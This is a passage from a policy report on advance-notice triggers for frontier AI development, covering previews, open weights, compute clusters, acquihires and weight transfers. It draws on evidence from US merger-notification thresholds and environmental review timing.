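| 300 | The developer publishes the weights | Probably, as a "substantial modification" |

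If a law required notice 30 days before general availability, the notice would be due on day 180, which is ten days before the preview only by chance. If the preview had begun on day 150 with 500 companies, outsiders would have used the model for a month before the authority heard of it. A developer could also call a product a "preview" for a year, with millions of users, and never reach general availability, so the notice would never be due.

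Counting the notice period back from the first outside use solves this problem. The June order does roughly that, because its window ends when the model is released to trusted partners. But those partners then wait longer for a tool that could help them defend themselves.

It also doesn't cover the later steps. A model that is safe enough for twenty companies with known employees may not be safe enough for anonymous subscribers, some of whom will spend weeks trying to get around its safeguards. The bill might cover this change, because it counts a change in how the developer deploys a model as a substantial modification if the change is significant and makes a new risk assessment necessary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for this. A rule that required, for example, a short update before the number of users rose more than tenfold would be easier to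 apply.

During a staged rollout, while twenty companies use the model on the developer's own servers, officials can learn from actual use and the developer can still withdraw it. If a notice law treated every preview as strictly as a full launch, developers might skip the preview.

### Published weights

The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled or could cut off. If it had published the weights, the same letter would have achieved almost nothing. New safeguards would have done just as little, because anyone with an old copy could have ignored the update.

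A late report on a hosted model therefore means a few days of exposure before an authority can act, but a late report on published weights comes too late for the authority to prevent anything. Yet SB 53 and the federal bill both set the deadline at the day of release in either case. The federal bill does list releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that had sold a hosted model for months would probably need a new assessment before publishing the weights.

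The August framework makes the opposite choice. Axios' sources say that it excludes open models entirely and that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The exclusion makes sense once people have downloaded a model, but much less sense in the weeks before release, the only period when a review could change the outcome.

Thirty days' notice would let an authority test the model in the form outside users will eventually have. Evaluators would test whether a hosted model's safeguards hold, but if the weights will be published, they should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and test a version without them. The EU code already suggests access to versions with minimal safeguards where these exist. If such a version gave real help to someone making a weapon, a notice duty alone would allow officials to ask the developer to offer the model as a service instead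 of publishing the weights, but not to require it. The developer could still change its plans on day 180.

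## The case for notice when chips, companies or model weights change hands

A developer that sells a model's weights to one buyer loses control of them as completely as one that publishes them, though only one more company can then run the model. A law could require notice before such a sale. But an "acquisition" in AI can also mean obtaining a large computing cluster, buying another company or hiring most of its staff. The chip order and the sale of the weights are 700 days apart on the invented timeline, so if a law only mentioned acquisitions, developers would not know when to give notice.

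### Large computing clusters

A large cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much power. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Notice of the order on day −300 would also leave more time for security work than notice before training, because the builders could still change the plans for the site.

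Executive Order 14110 included a duty of this kind from 2023 until its revocation. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order's interim definition covered any set of machines in a single data centre that was networked at over 100 gigabits a second and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

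Reaching that limit takes 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example of a compute threshold would have reached only half of it, yet they passed 10^26 FLOP on day 58. A company could therefore have owed a report on a model but not on the cluster that trained it. It could also have stayed below the limit by dividing its chips between two data centres. The order also didn't specify numerical precision, although many chips perform about twice as many operations a second when they use less precise numbers.

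The date when a company obtains a cluster is at least clearer than the date when it first uses a model internally. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* reports that Poolside, a start-up that builds AI models for coding, had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. If an authority required notice when companies reserved chips, it would receive some notices about clusters they never got, just as it would receive notices about training runs that failed.

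A cluster notice also reveals little about what the chips will do, since they might train ten models or spend years serving customers. It would be more useful for checking other notices. If a developer gave notice of a training run in a data centre that wasn't on the authority's list, or if nobody had declared a use for a listed cluster, officials would know whom to ask.

### Rented compute

Many developers rent their chips, so they can obtain a cluster without any change of owner. Anthropic has a multi-year deal worth $45 billion for computing capacity from SpaceX, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX cracks a $60B deal within days of Nasdaq debut*. Under a duty like the one in order 14110, SpaceX would report the cluster because it possesses it, but the authority wouldn't necessarily learn who was training models there. (The order separately told the Commerce Department to propose reporting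 by cloud companies about foreign customers who trained certain large models. That left out American customers.)

Competition law doesn't fill this gap. According to the law firm Weil, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, largely because their computing and distribution agreements were non-exclusive. That is a reasonable test of whether Google controls Anthropic, but it doesn't help officials find out where Anthropic will train its next model.

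A notice law could instead apply to anyone who gains the use of a certain amount of computing power, by purchase or lease, for more than, say, 30 days. Tenants would have to add up their leases, since otherwise they could avoid giving notice by renting a third of that amount from each of three cloud companies. The owner would still report the building, because a tenant may know little about the building's physical security.

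### Buying a company, or only its staff and technology

The case for notice before the sale of a developer is that the new owner may have weaker safeguards. It could dismiss the security team, lift restrictions on customers or move the weights to a less protected data centre. With a month's warning, an authority could ask the buyer which protections it intended to keep.

Ordinary purchases often come with more warning than that. In April 2026, SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). Federal trade authorities then reviewed the deal, SatNews (2026) reports. SpaceX completed the purchase almost four months after the announcement, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026).

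However, large technology companies have found ways to get what they want from a start-up without buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a developer of AI models and chatbots, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. The CMA still treated the arrangements as a merger, reasoning that acquiring a team with relevant know-how, "even without further assets", may be enough, as quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring*. It cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

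US authorities have been slower to reach a view on similar deals. In August 2024, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and hired its two founders and several other employees. CTech cites a report that Google considered the return of one founder, Noam Shazeer, the main reason for the price. Nine months later, Sisco (2025) reported in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid merger review. Google replied that it had no ownership stake in Character.AI and that the company remained separate, according to a Reuters report carried by WKZO.

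Nvidia announced the same type of deal in December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's founder and other executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion. A letter from Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) gives it as $20 billion and says the deal appears "structured to evade scrutiny". Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq* reports that the companies didn't file the deal for competition review. The Justice Department began investigating soon after the announcement and was still investigating in September 2026.

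The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* explains why the department may find it hard to win. The test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. The department could seek fines, but according to the article, Nvidia is unlikely to have to undo the deal.

Nvidia has since made a similar arrangement with Poolside. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that Nvidia is licensing the software Poolside used to build its models, offering jobs to 109 of its staff and investing another $1 billion in the company. Poolside told investors in a letter that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (a purchase made mainly to obtain staff). Poolside's three founders are staying.

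| Deal | What the buyer obtained | Was a merger filing due? | What the antitrust authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Almost all staff and a licence | Not in Britain, where filing is voluntary | The CMA treated it as a merger and cleared it |
| Google and Character.AI | Founders, some staff and a licence | Disputed | The Justice Department opened an investigation |
| Nvidia and Groq | Founder, other executives and a licence | Disputed; the companies didn't file | The Justice Department opened an investigation |
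| Nvidia and Poolside | Up to 109 staff, a licence and a minority stake | Possibly, for the shares | No known action |
| SpaceX and Cursor | The whole company | Almost certainly, given its size | Federal authorities reviewed it before completion |

A notice duty that depended on the sale of a company would probably have missed the first four deals. The CMA's broader test would catch more of them, but its investigation shows why a late review can't replace advance notice. The CMA gave its decision on 4 September 2024, according to its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), 169 days after Microsoft announced the hiring.

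Missing these deals may matter less for safety than for competition, though. Engineers who move to a richer company take know-how with them, but they still need a lot of compute to turn it into a new frontier model, and a notice before training would cover that run. The company they leave may be the more urgent concern. If a company that had lost almost its whole team, as Inflection did, still held a dangerous model, it might have too few people to guard the weights or respond to an incident.

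Legislators could therefore require a developer to give notice before it signs an agreement that lets another company hire, for example, a quarter of its technical staff. The number of job offers in the Poolside deal suggests that companies can count these hires in advance. A buyer could avoid the rule by recruiting people one at a time without an agreement, and a law to prevent this would interfere with employees' freedom to change jobs.

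### Registration and ownership disclosure

A competition authority can approve a buyer with poor security, because its job is to protect competition. Registration laws are closer to what a notice regime needs, because an AI authority can learn from them who owns each large developer.

Section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The developer would have to renew the statement every year, or by the date it transfers ownership of a frontier model if that comes sooner. It would also have to renew the statement if the reported information changed materially. The bill has sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

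New York has enacted a similar duty. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a renewed statement every two years, and whenever ownership of a frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

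Both texts require a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only owners of 50% or more. Poolside was worth $12 billion before Nvidia invested $1 billion, so if nobody else invested, Nvidia received about 7.7%. If Poolside were a large frontier developer, it would have to report that stake while it was private but not if it were publicly traded. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal describe how Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, and Scale's chief executive left to run Meta's new AI laboratory. A publicly traded developer would not have to report a stake of that size.

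These duties provide little advance notice. A seller could renew its statement on day 400, the day it handed over the weights. The federal bill also gives a new developer 90 days to register after it first qualifies as large. If the invented developer already met the financial tests, it could qualify when training started on day 0 and register on day 90, when pretraining ended.

The renewed statement might not mention the transferred model. The bill requires only the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and New York's list is nearly the same. New York's office can demand further information, so it could ask for the model's name, the buyer and the new location of the weights. Congress could add these items to the federal bill and move the deadline to 30 days before the transfer.

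The penalties are small as well. The federal bill would fine a developer $10,000 for each day without a current statement, and New York's fine is $1,000 a day. A month's delay would cost a developer $300,000 under the federal bill, or 0.005% of what Nvidia is paying for Poolside's licence. But the government could also ask a court to order compliance with the bill, which would worry a developer with other models in use much more than the fine.

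### Buyers that never trained a model

The strongest reason to require advance notice of weight transfers is that a buyer can obtain a frontier model without a cluster, a training run or a research team of its own. If the buyer has never trained such a model, all the earlier notices will have come from someone else.

The FRONTIER Act bill handles sales of model weights badly. It defines a frontier developer as an organisation that has trained a frontier model or started to. A company that bought only the weights could run the model without meeting that definition, so it wouldn't owe the reports the bill requires on releases and safety incidents. If it bought the whole company instead, the original developer would become a subsidiary and keep its duties. A seller and buyer who wanted to avoid the law would therefore have a reason to transfer only the weights. The buyer might come under the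 law if it later trained the model further, because the bill counts the original compute together with subsequent fine-tuning, but it could do plenty of harm without any further training.

A transfer also happens quickly and leaves little for outsiders to see. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 27 minutes. Reversing a transfer is much harder. Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, was being unwound in August 2026, according to The Information (2026). Even after a company returns shares and staff, nobody can easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

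The parties usually negotiate such a sale for weeks, so a notice on day 370 wouldn't have to delay it much. The notice could name the model and the buyer, and describe where the buyer will keep the weights, who will have access and which safeguards will remain. If the buyer's security was poor, officials could help improve it or ask the seller to keep the weights and sell access instead.

### Licences, copies and theft

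A trigger that depends on a change of ownership doesn't cover licensing. A developer could give another company a full set of weights under a non-exclusive licence and still own the model, so neither registration rule would clearly require a renewal. A licence can also grant extensive rights without a sale. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* describes how Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, while OpenAI kept rights to commercialise it.

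Requiring notice for every copy would be too broad. A developer that runs its model in five rented data centres has copies in buildings that belong to other companies, and it may move them often. A better rule would require notice only when another organisation will be able to run or change the model without the developer's control. The developer would have to give notice before giving a licensee its own copy, but not before placing a copy with a data-centre owner that only hosts the developer's service. The law should also exempt weights that the developer has already published.

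Even this narrower rule would produce many notices about transfers that barely change the risk. When SpaceX merged with xAI, a frontier developer, in 2026, Elon Musk already ran both companies, so the merger may have changed little about who could use the models or how well the staff protected them. A company might also move weights between two subsidiaries for tax reasons while the same people guard the same servers. Legislators could exempt transfers within a corporate group if the security arrangements and the people with access stay the same. For other sales, a short form would cost very little compared with the price of a frontier model.

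A thief will not give notice, but the FRONTIER Act bill would require the developer to report stolen weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe they were stolen. If the developer takes a month to discover the theft, the authority may not hear of it for 33 days, and by then the thief could already have passed the model on. A register of lawful transfers might help investigators recognise an unauthorised copy, but only if they come across somebody running it.

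## Can developers stay below the trigger? Evidence from merger notification

Most of the AI triggers depend on a number or definition that a developer might arrange to avoid. Merger law offers good evidence of how companies respond to such triggers, because American companies have had to notify the government of large mergers since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) of 1976. Before then, rivals could merge quietly and hope to combine their operations too thoroughly for anyone to separate them. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, describes an extreme case. After El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

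### From signing to closing

Whether a deal needs a notice depends first on its value. Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026) gives the current minimum as $133.9 million. Between that figure and $535.5 million, the companies have to file only if, roughly, one has sales or assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars and the other in the tens of millions. Above $535.5 million, their size no longer matters. A young company with valuable ideas but few assets can fail this size test, so a buyer could pay $500 million for an AI start-up without filing.

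The companies can file once they have signed a contract or a letter of intent, if they swear that they intend to complete the deal. Both companies send a form to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. The fee ranges from $35,000 to $2.46 million, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*. Then they wait, usually for 30 days. If they file on 10 March and hear nothing, they can close the deal after 9 April.

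An agency with concerns about a deal can issue a "second request" for more documents and data, which extends the waiting period until both companies have substantially complied, and normally for another 30 days after that. The agency then has to go to court to stop the deal. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) describes one such case, in which the FTC and several states sued on 2 December 2026 to block Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst, two months after the companies certified that they had complied. Few deals reach court. The agencies received about 213 notices a month in the 2026 fiscal year and let most of the deals go ahead.

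Companies that close a deal or start running the other business before the waiting period ends risk a fine of more than $50,000 a day. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had taken control of some of the target's operations too soon. Faulty filings can cost much more. Robinson reports that the investment firm KKR faces a proposed $250 million penalty for alleged filing violations, though a court had not yet approved the penalty as of early December 2026.

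The HSR trigger therefore falls after the companies commit to a deal but before they complete it. They have agreed on a price, so the agencies are reviewing a concrete deal, but the businesses are still separate. Notices on days −30 and 180 of the invented AI timeline would fall at similar points, shortly before training and shortly before release.

### What happened when the threshold rose

A law signed in December 2000 raised the minimum from $15 million to $50 million, effective 1 February 2001. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses this sudden change to study what companies do when a notice duty disappears. It covers about 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011 and compares newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. The yearly averages below come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018).

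| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations of newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Notices of deals still covered | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations of deals still covered | 286 | 250 |

The agencies kept their power to investigate small mergers. But once companies stopped telling them about these deals, investigations fell by more than 90%, compared with 13% for the deals that companies still had to report.

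Wollmann then separated mergers between companies in the same industry from other mergers, because an antitrust investigation poses little threat to the others. Mergers within an industry rose sharply relative to the rest among the newly exempt deals, but not among the larger ones. Wollmann estimates that the change led to about 324 extra mergers between competitors each year, and concludes that the notice duty had been deterring such mergers.

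Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but disputes that they were harmful or underhand. The industry categories in the data are often at least ten times as broad as a real market, so two companies in the same category may not compete. The agencies also blocked few mergers before or after the change (13 a year, then 9), so any effect on blocked deals is hard to detect. Some companies may have preferred deals with less paperwork. These are fair criticisms, and Wollmann made some of them in the original article. A company that buys a small rival because it no longer has to file isn't disguising anything, so the study mostly measures leakage rather than gaming.

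Wollmann's later article, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, gives better evidence of intent. It covers about 123,000 mergers, and companies had not published the price in 60% of them. After 2001, the number of mergers with unpublished prices rose nearly 50% relative to those with published ones. The rise was concentrated in mergers between competitors, and most of the prices that Wollmann could infer from annual accounts were between $10 million and $100 million. Many antitrust lawyers warn clients that announcing an exempt deal can attract an investigation. Some companies probably took this advice, though the data can't show why any particular company withheld its price.

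Letting mergers go unreported may have been expensive for the public. Wollmann estimated that requiring notice of every merger of kidney dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017 would have produced benefits of about $2 billion at a cost of $10 million, according to Microeconomic Insights' summary of the research, *How to Get Away with Merger*.

### Deals just below the line

A more direct test for gaming is to compare the number of deals just below the threshold with the number just above it. The two should be about equal if companies ignore the threshold. Wollmann decided against this test for the 2001 change because people like round prices. There were 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only five to ten in each of the nearby $100,000 price bands that Wollmann checked. But since 2005 the threshold has changed every year and is usually not a round number (one was $133.9 million), so a preference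 for round prices is a much weaker explanation for clustering below it.

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart used these annual changes in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*. They studied 19,886 American deals from 2001 to early 2020 and found 366 within 10% below the threshold and 274 within 10% above it. They counted 176 deals in the $2.5 million just below the threshold, compared with 121 expected from the pattern elsewhere, and 96 just above it, compared with 141 expected. They found no such clustering away from the threshold, in industries that are always exempt, or around the following year's threshold.

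Their data also suggest two ways companies might lower the official price. Deals just below the line were more likely than those just above it to include an earnout, a later payment that depends on how well the business does (16% against 11%). The buyer has some discretion in valuing an earnout, which can help keep the deal's value under the threshold. The target's chief executive was also more likely to have a continuing financial tie to the buyer (80% against 68%), which could explain why a chief executive would accept a lower price for the shareholders.

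Together, these findings are strong evidence that some companies adjust deals to stay below the threshold, but they can't identify which companies. Perhaps 55 of the 176 deals just below the threshold wouldn't have been there without it, and the count doesn't distinguish them from the other 121. Wollmann also found no clustering among dialysis deals and thought companies feared the legal risk, so the practice may vary by industry.

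In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) studied a more specific motive: whether drug companies buy small competitors just to shut down drugs that threaten their own. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects and called an acquisition overlapping if the buyer already had a drug that treated the same type of disease in the same way. Buyers were 23.4% less likely to continue developing an overlapping drug than a non-overlapping one.

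Overlapping deals also clustered just below the threshold for notice, while other deals did not. (For drug start-ups, which usually have few assets, this is the higher of the two thresholds.) The drugs in deals just below the line fared worse:

| Drugs acquired | Within 5% below | Within 5% above |
|---|---|---|
| Real threshold: launched | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Real threshold: discontinued | 94.6% | 83.3% |
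| False threshold: launched | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| False threshold: discontinued | 88.9% | 93.0% |

The false threshold, set at three-quarters of the real one, tests whether cheaper drugs are simply worse. The small differences there suggest that they aren't, at least over such a narrow range of prices. But the samples near the threshold are small (1.8% would be one drug in 56), so a few more launches would change the result a lot. *Killing Innovation*, an article in a Yale law journal, also discusses several innocent reasons a buyer may have to drop a drug, such as a safety problem that affects a whole class of drugs. Those reasons could explain why buyers abandon overlapping drugs, but not why the prices of overlapping deals cluster below the threshold.

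Clustering just below a threshold seems to be a small part of how companies respond to it. Kepler and colleagues' 55 extra deals come to about three a year, while Wollmann estimates 324 extra mergers a year, mostly well below the line. The methods are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. Deals can also do harm without any manipulation. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) found that unreported purchases of publicly traded companies, where manipulating the price is unlikely, were still followed by less research spending and less competition than other mergers. An AI authority that looked only for training runs just below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably miss most of the threshold's effect.

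### Rules against avoidance

American law already forbids the behaviour that Kepler and colleagues found. Under the FTC's rules, the agencies disregard any transaction or device used for the purpose of avoiding a notice, and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. The continued clustering suggests that this rule isn't enough. The rule is weak because it depends on purpose, and a company can nearly always give a commercial reason for an earnout. An AI developer could just as easily give a technical reason for stopping a training run early.

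A rule that adds up linked deals works without proof that the buyer meant to avoid notification. A buyer that purchases assets from the same seller twice within 180 days generally has to combine the values of the two purchases, and shares it already holds count towards the value of a new purchase. The same principle supports counting all the compute that goes into one model. An AI law wouldn't need the 180-day limit, since a developer keeps the benefit of earlier training for as long as it keeps the weights.

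Even a good rule for adding up the value of a deal will miss some deals if it leaves out part of the price. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose a decade of unreported acquisitions. Wollmann notes that the companies would have had to report many of them if the thresholds had included debt, deferred pay and milestone payments. A compute threshold would have a similar gap if it left out the compute used for reinforcement learning or for generating synthetic data.

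Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a handful of very large platforms, called gatekeepers, must inform the European Commission of every planned acquisition of a digital business, however small, after they agree the deal but before they complete it. The duty imposes no waiting period of its own and is the closest thing in merger law to a pure advance notice duty. A gatekeeper can't avoid it by lowering the price. A law could similarly require a few named AI developers to give notice of every new model they plan to put to serious use, however little compute was used to train it. Such a law would have covered the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but it wouldn't cover companies that aren't on the list.

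Another approach is a call-in power, which lets an authority demand a filing for a deal below the threshold. Italy used its power in 2024 to call in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software shares out work among AI chips. It referred the deal to the European Commission, which cleared it that December. A call-in power makes gaming much less rewarding, because a company that lowers its price to stay below the threshold may have to file anyway. But it also leaves honest companies unsure whether they will have to file.

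The Commission tried to get the same result without such a power. In September 2020 the gene-sequencing company Illumina announced it would buy Grail, a cancer-detection start-up. Stibbe's *Killing three birds with one stone* explains that the deal was below every relevant threshold because Grail had no European revenue. After a complaint, the Commission invited national governments to refer the deal under Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation, and France did. The Commission then prohibited the merger and fined Illumina €432 million for closing it early.

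On 3 September 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no authority to review the deal. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Illumina/GRAIL*, the court found that Article 22 existed to help countries that had no merger law, not to catch every deal that might escape review. The court said that if the thresholds were too high, legislators would have to change them. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine.

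The judgment also made the gatekeepers' notices less useful. The Commission still learns about small deals but may be unable to review them. JD Supra's *Illumina/Grail* points out that without the judgment, the Commission could have taken up any gatekeeper deal that a national authority referred to it, whereas now it depends on countries with their own call-in powers.

The EU's AI Act is in a better position because it expressly allows the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. But the Commission would first have to learn of the model, which is hard if the developer keeps it for its own staff.

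### The filing form that a court struck down

Companies can also challenge what a notice must contain. In October 2024 the FTC issued a new HSR form that required far more information, and companies began using it on 10 February 2025. National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026) reports that, by the FTC's own account, the form more than tripled the time and expense of filing.

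The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck the form down. The HSR Act allows the FTC to demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger is illegal, and the judge held that the agency had not shown that the additions met this test. An appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the appeal, so the old one returned on 19 March. Dechert's *Fifth Circuit Denies FTC Stay; Pre-2025 HSR Rules Reinstated* (2026) reports that companies may still use the new form.

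The FTC asked the appeals court to suspend the case until the end of 2026 while the agency considered a replacement rule, according to Willkie's *FTC Asks Fifth Circuit to Put HSR Rules Appeal on Hold* (2026). The court agreed and has not ruled on whether the judge was right, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule*. Throughout the dispute, the same deals have required notice, and the agencies have been able to ask for more information during the waiting period.

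An AI agency with a vague power to collect "relevant" information could lose the same kind of case, particularly since it could not cite a fifty-year record of using notices. Legislators could reduce the risk by listing the main items, such as dates, compute, location and test results, in the law itself. They could then let the agency ask follow-up questions about the few models that worry it, as the merger agencies do with second requests.

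### How the five AI triggers compare

| Trigger | Does it depend on a number? | How a developer could split it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Usually, since small runs need an exemption | Several short runs on one model | Little, unless a cloud company supplies the chips |
| Compute threshold | Yes | Separate runs, or specialist models that it combines later | The same |
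| Internal use | Not if the trigger is access | Small trials in separate teams | Almost nothing |
| External release | No | Private previews | The public launch and some previews |
| Transfer | Yes for chips, no for weights | Leases from several cloud companies, or a licence combined with hiring | Buildings and announced deals, but not the copying of weights |

The clustering studies apply most directly to compute thresholds and chip purchases, where a developer can aim for a figure just under the limit. The other triggers depend on definitions instead of numerical limits, and the licensing and hiring deals in the AI industry suggest that companies can avoid a definition at least as easily as a limit.

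Whether regulators can see an activity may matter more than whether its trigger is numerical. After 2001, the merger agencies could still investigate any exempt deal they heard about, but they investigated very few. A call-in power would therefore work best for public releases. For internal use, a developer that wrongly decides it has no duty to file would be about as hard to detect as a company that buys a small rival and doesn't publish the price.

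### One party and a movable end

The buyer and seller in a merger have to agree on any step they take to avoid a notice. If they lower the official price, the seller loses money unless the buyer compensates it in some other way, and that arrangement leaves contracts that an investigator can read. A developer, by contrast, can end a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP without anyone else's consent, and the only evidence of its reason may be a conversation between an engineer and a lawyer.

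Training also has no equivalent of a merger's closing date, after which the buyer owns the business. A developer can stop below the threshold, use the model for two months and then resume. If the threshold changes in the meantime, someone has to decide which version applies. Merger law uses the threshold in force when the deal closes, but for a training run the threshold in force at the start would be fairer, because a developer can't give advance notice under a rule that doesn't exist yet.

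In one respect a compute threshold is harder to game than a price. An earnout can reduce a deal's official value while the buyer still gets the whole company, but a developer that cuts compute gets a weaker model. Suppose it had planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and cuts this to 0.99 × 10^26 to avoid a notice. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, making up for the cut takes about two and a half months of progress:

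9 × log₂(1.2 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 2.5 months

Few developers would give up two and a half months to avoid a short form. If the notice started a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, like the one Amodei proposed for AI research, the decision would be much closer. Staying below the trigger would also be more tempting to a developer that had planned to use only slightly more than 10^26, because it would give up very little.

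The consequences of filing are probably the main reason for caution in applying the merger evidence to AI. An HSR notice starts a waiting period and can end in a lawsuit, so companies have a lot to gain by not filing. A duty only to notify an AI authority should produce less gaming, as long as developers believe that nothing worse will follow. They may not believe this after June 2026, when the government forced two Anthropic models off the market.

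### What would settle the question

Counting models on either side of a compute threshold will not show for years whether developers are deliberately staying below it. Kepler and colleagues needed nearly 20,000 deals, of which about 3% were within 10% of the merger notification threshold. If the same share of 300 large models fell that close to a compute threshold, there would be about ten of them, and a split of six below and four above could easily be chance. The EU also allows a 30% margin of error in compute estimates, so some models could be counted on the wrong side. A figure below the threshold would not prove that a particular developer was avoiding it either, because more efficient training methods would produce the same figure.

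Records of planned compute would reveal avoidance better than records of the total used. If developers had to record, when approving a run, how much compute they expected it to use, an authority could look for runs that shrank from just above the threshold to just below it. It could then check whether runs shrank just as often around a false threshold, such as 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham and colleagues did the same kind of check with acquisition prices in the drug industry. The authority would also need records from runs below the threshold, which it could collect in confidence from a sample of developers.

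If Congress or a state lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, researchers would have another test of whether developers stay below the trigger. They could compare the newly covered models with those that had always been covered, as Wollmann did for mergers, and check whether developers trained fewer models between the two thresholds, split more runs or moved compute into stages that the law didn't count. They would need several years of comparable figures from before the change, which most developers don't currently publish.

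Internal documents could settle individual cases. An email in which a lawyer asks the engineers to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 would be better evidence of intent than anything in the merger studies. An authority would need the power to request such documents, and employees who handed them over would need legal protection.

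## How early is too early? Evidence from the timing of environmental review

The timing of a merger notice causes little trouble, because companies file once they have signed the deal. Environmental law has no such obvious moment. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they decide to build, fund or approve it. Judges have argued ever since about how far ahead of that decision the study must come.

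For a project with significant effects, the agency writes an environmental impact statement, which covers the expected harm, the alternatives and any resources that the agency could not get back. An agency that doesn't know whether the effects will be significant can write a shorter environmental assessment first, and stop there if it finds that they won't be.

NEPA does not forbid harmful choices. An agency can build a road even if its own study finds that the road will ruin a wetland, unless another law prevents it. *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) quotes an opinion in which Justice Kavanaugh called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock." An advance notice duty for AI would similarly require developers to give notice of their plans without forbidding them to proceed.

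### A reactor still in development

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission was spending over $100 million a year to develop the fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The Commission accepted that it owed an environmental impact statement for each test plant, but not for the whole programme. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued. The trial judge ruled for the Commission but struggled to say when a statement would be due, except that it was plainly too early when scientists had only E = mc² and would be far too late once the country had a thousand breeder reactors.

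*Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973) is the environmental case closest to AI, because it concerns a technology that was still in development. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the Commission. The judges saw the dilemma that Collingridge described seven years later, between guessing early and learning too late. They concluded that the environmental impact statement should come "late enough in the development process to contain meaningful information", but early enough to affect the decision.

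To find that point, the court asked four questions. How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon? How much can the agency already say about its effects and the alternatives? To what extent is the programme making irreversible commitments? How severe would the effects be?

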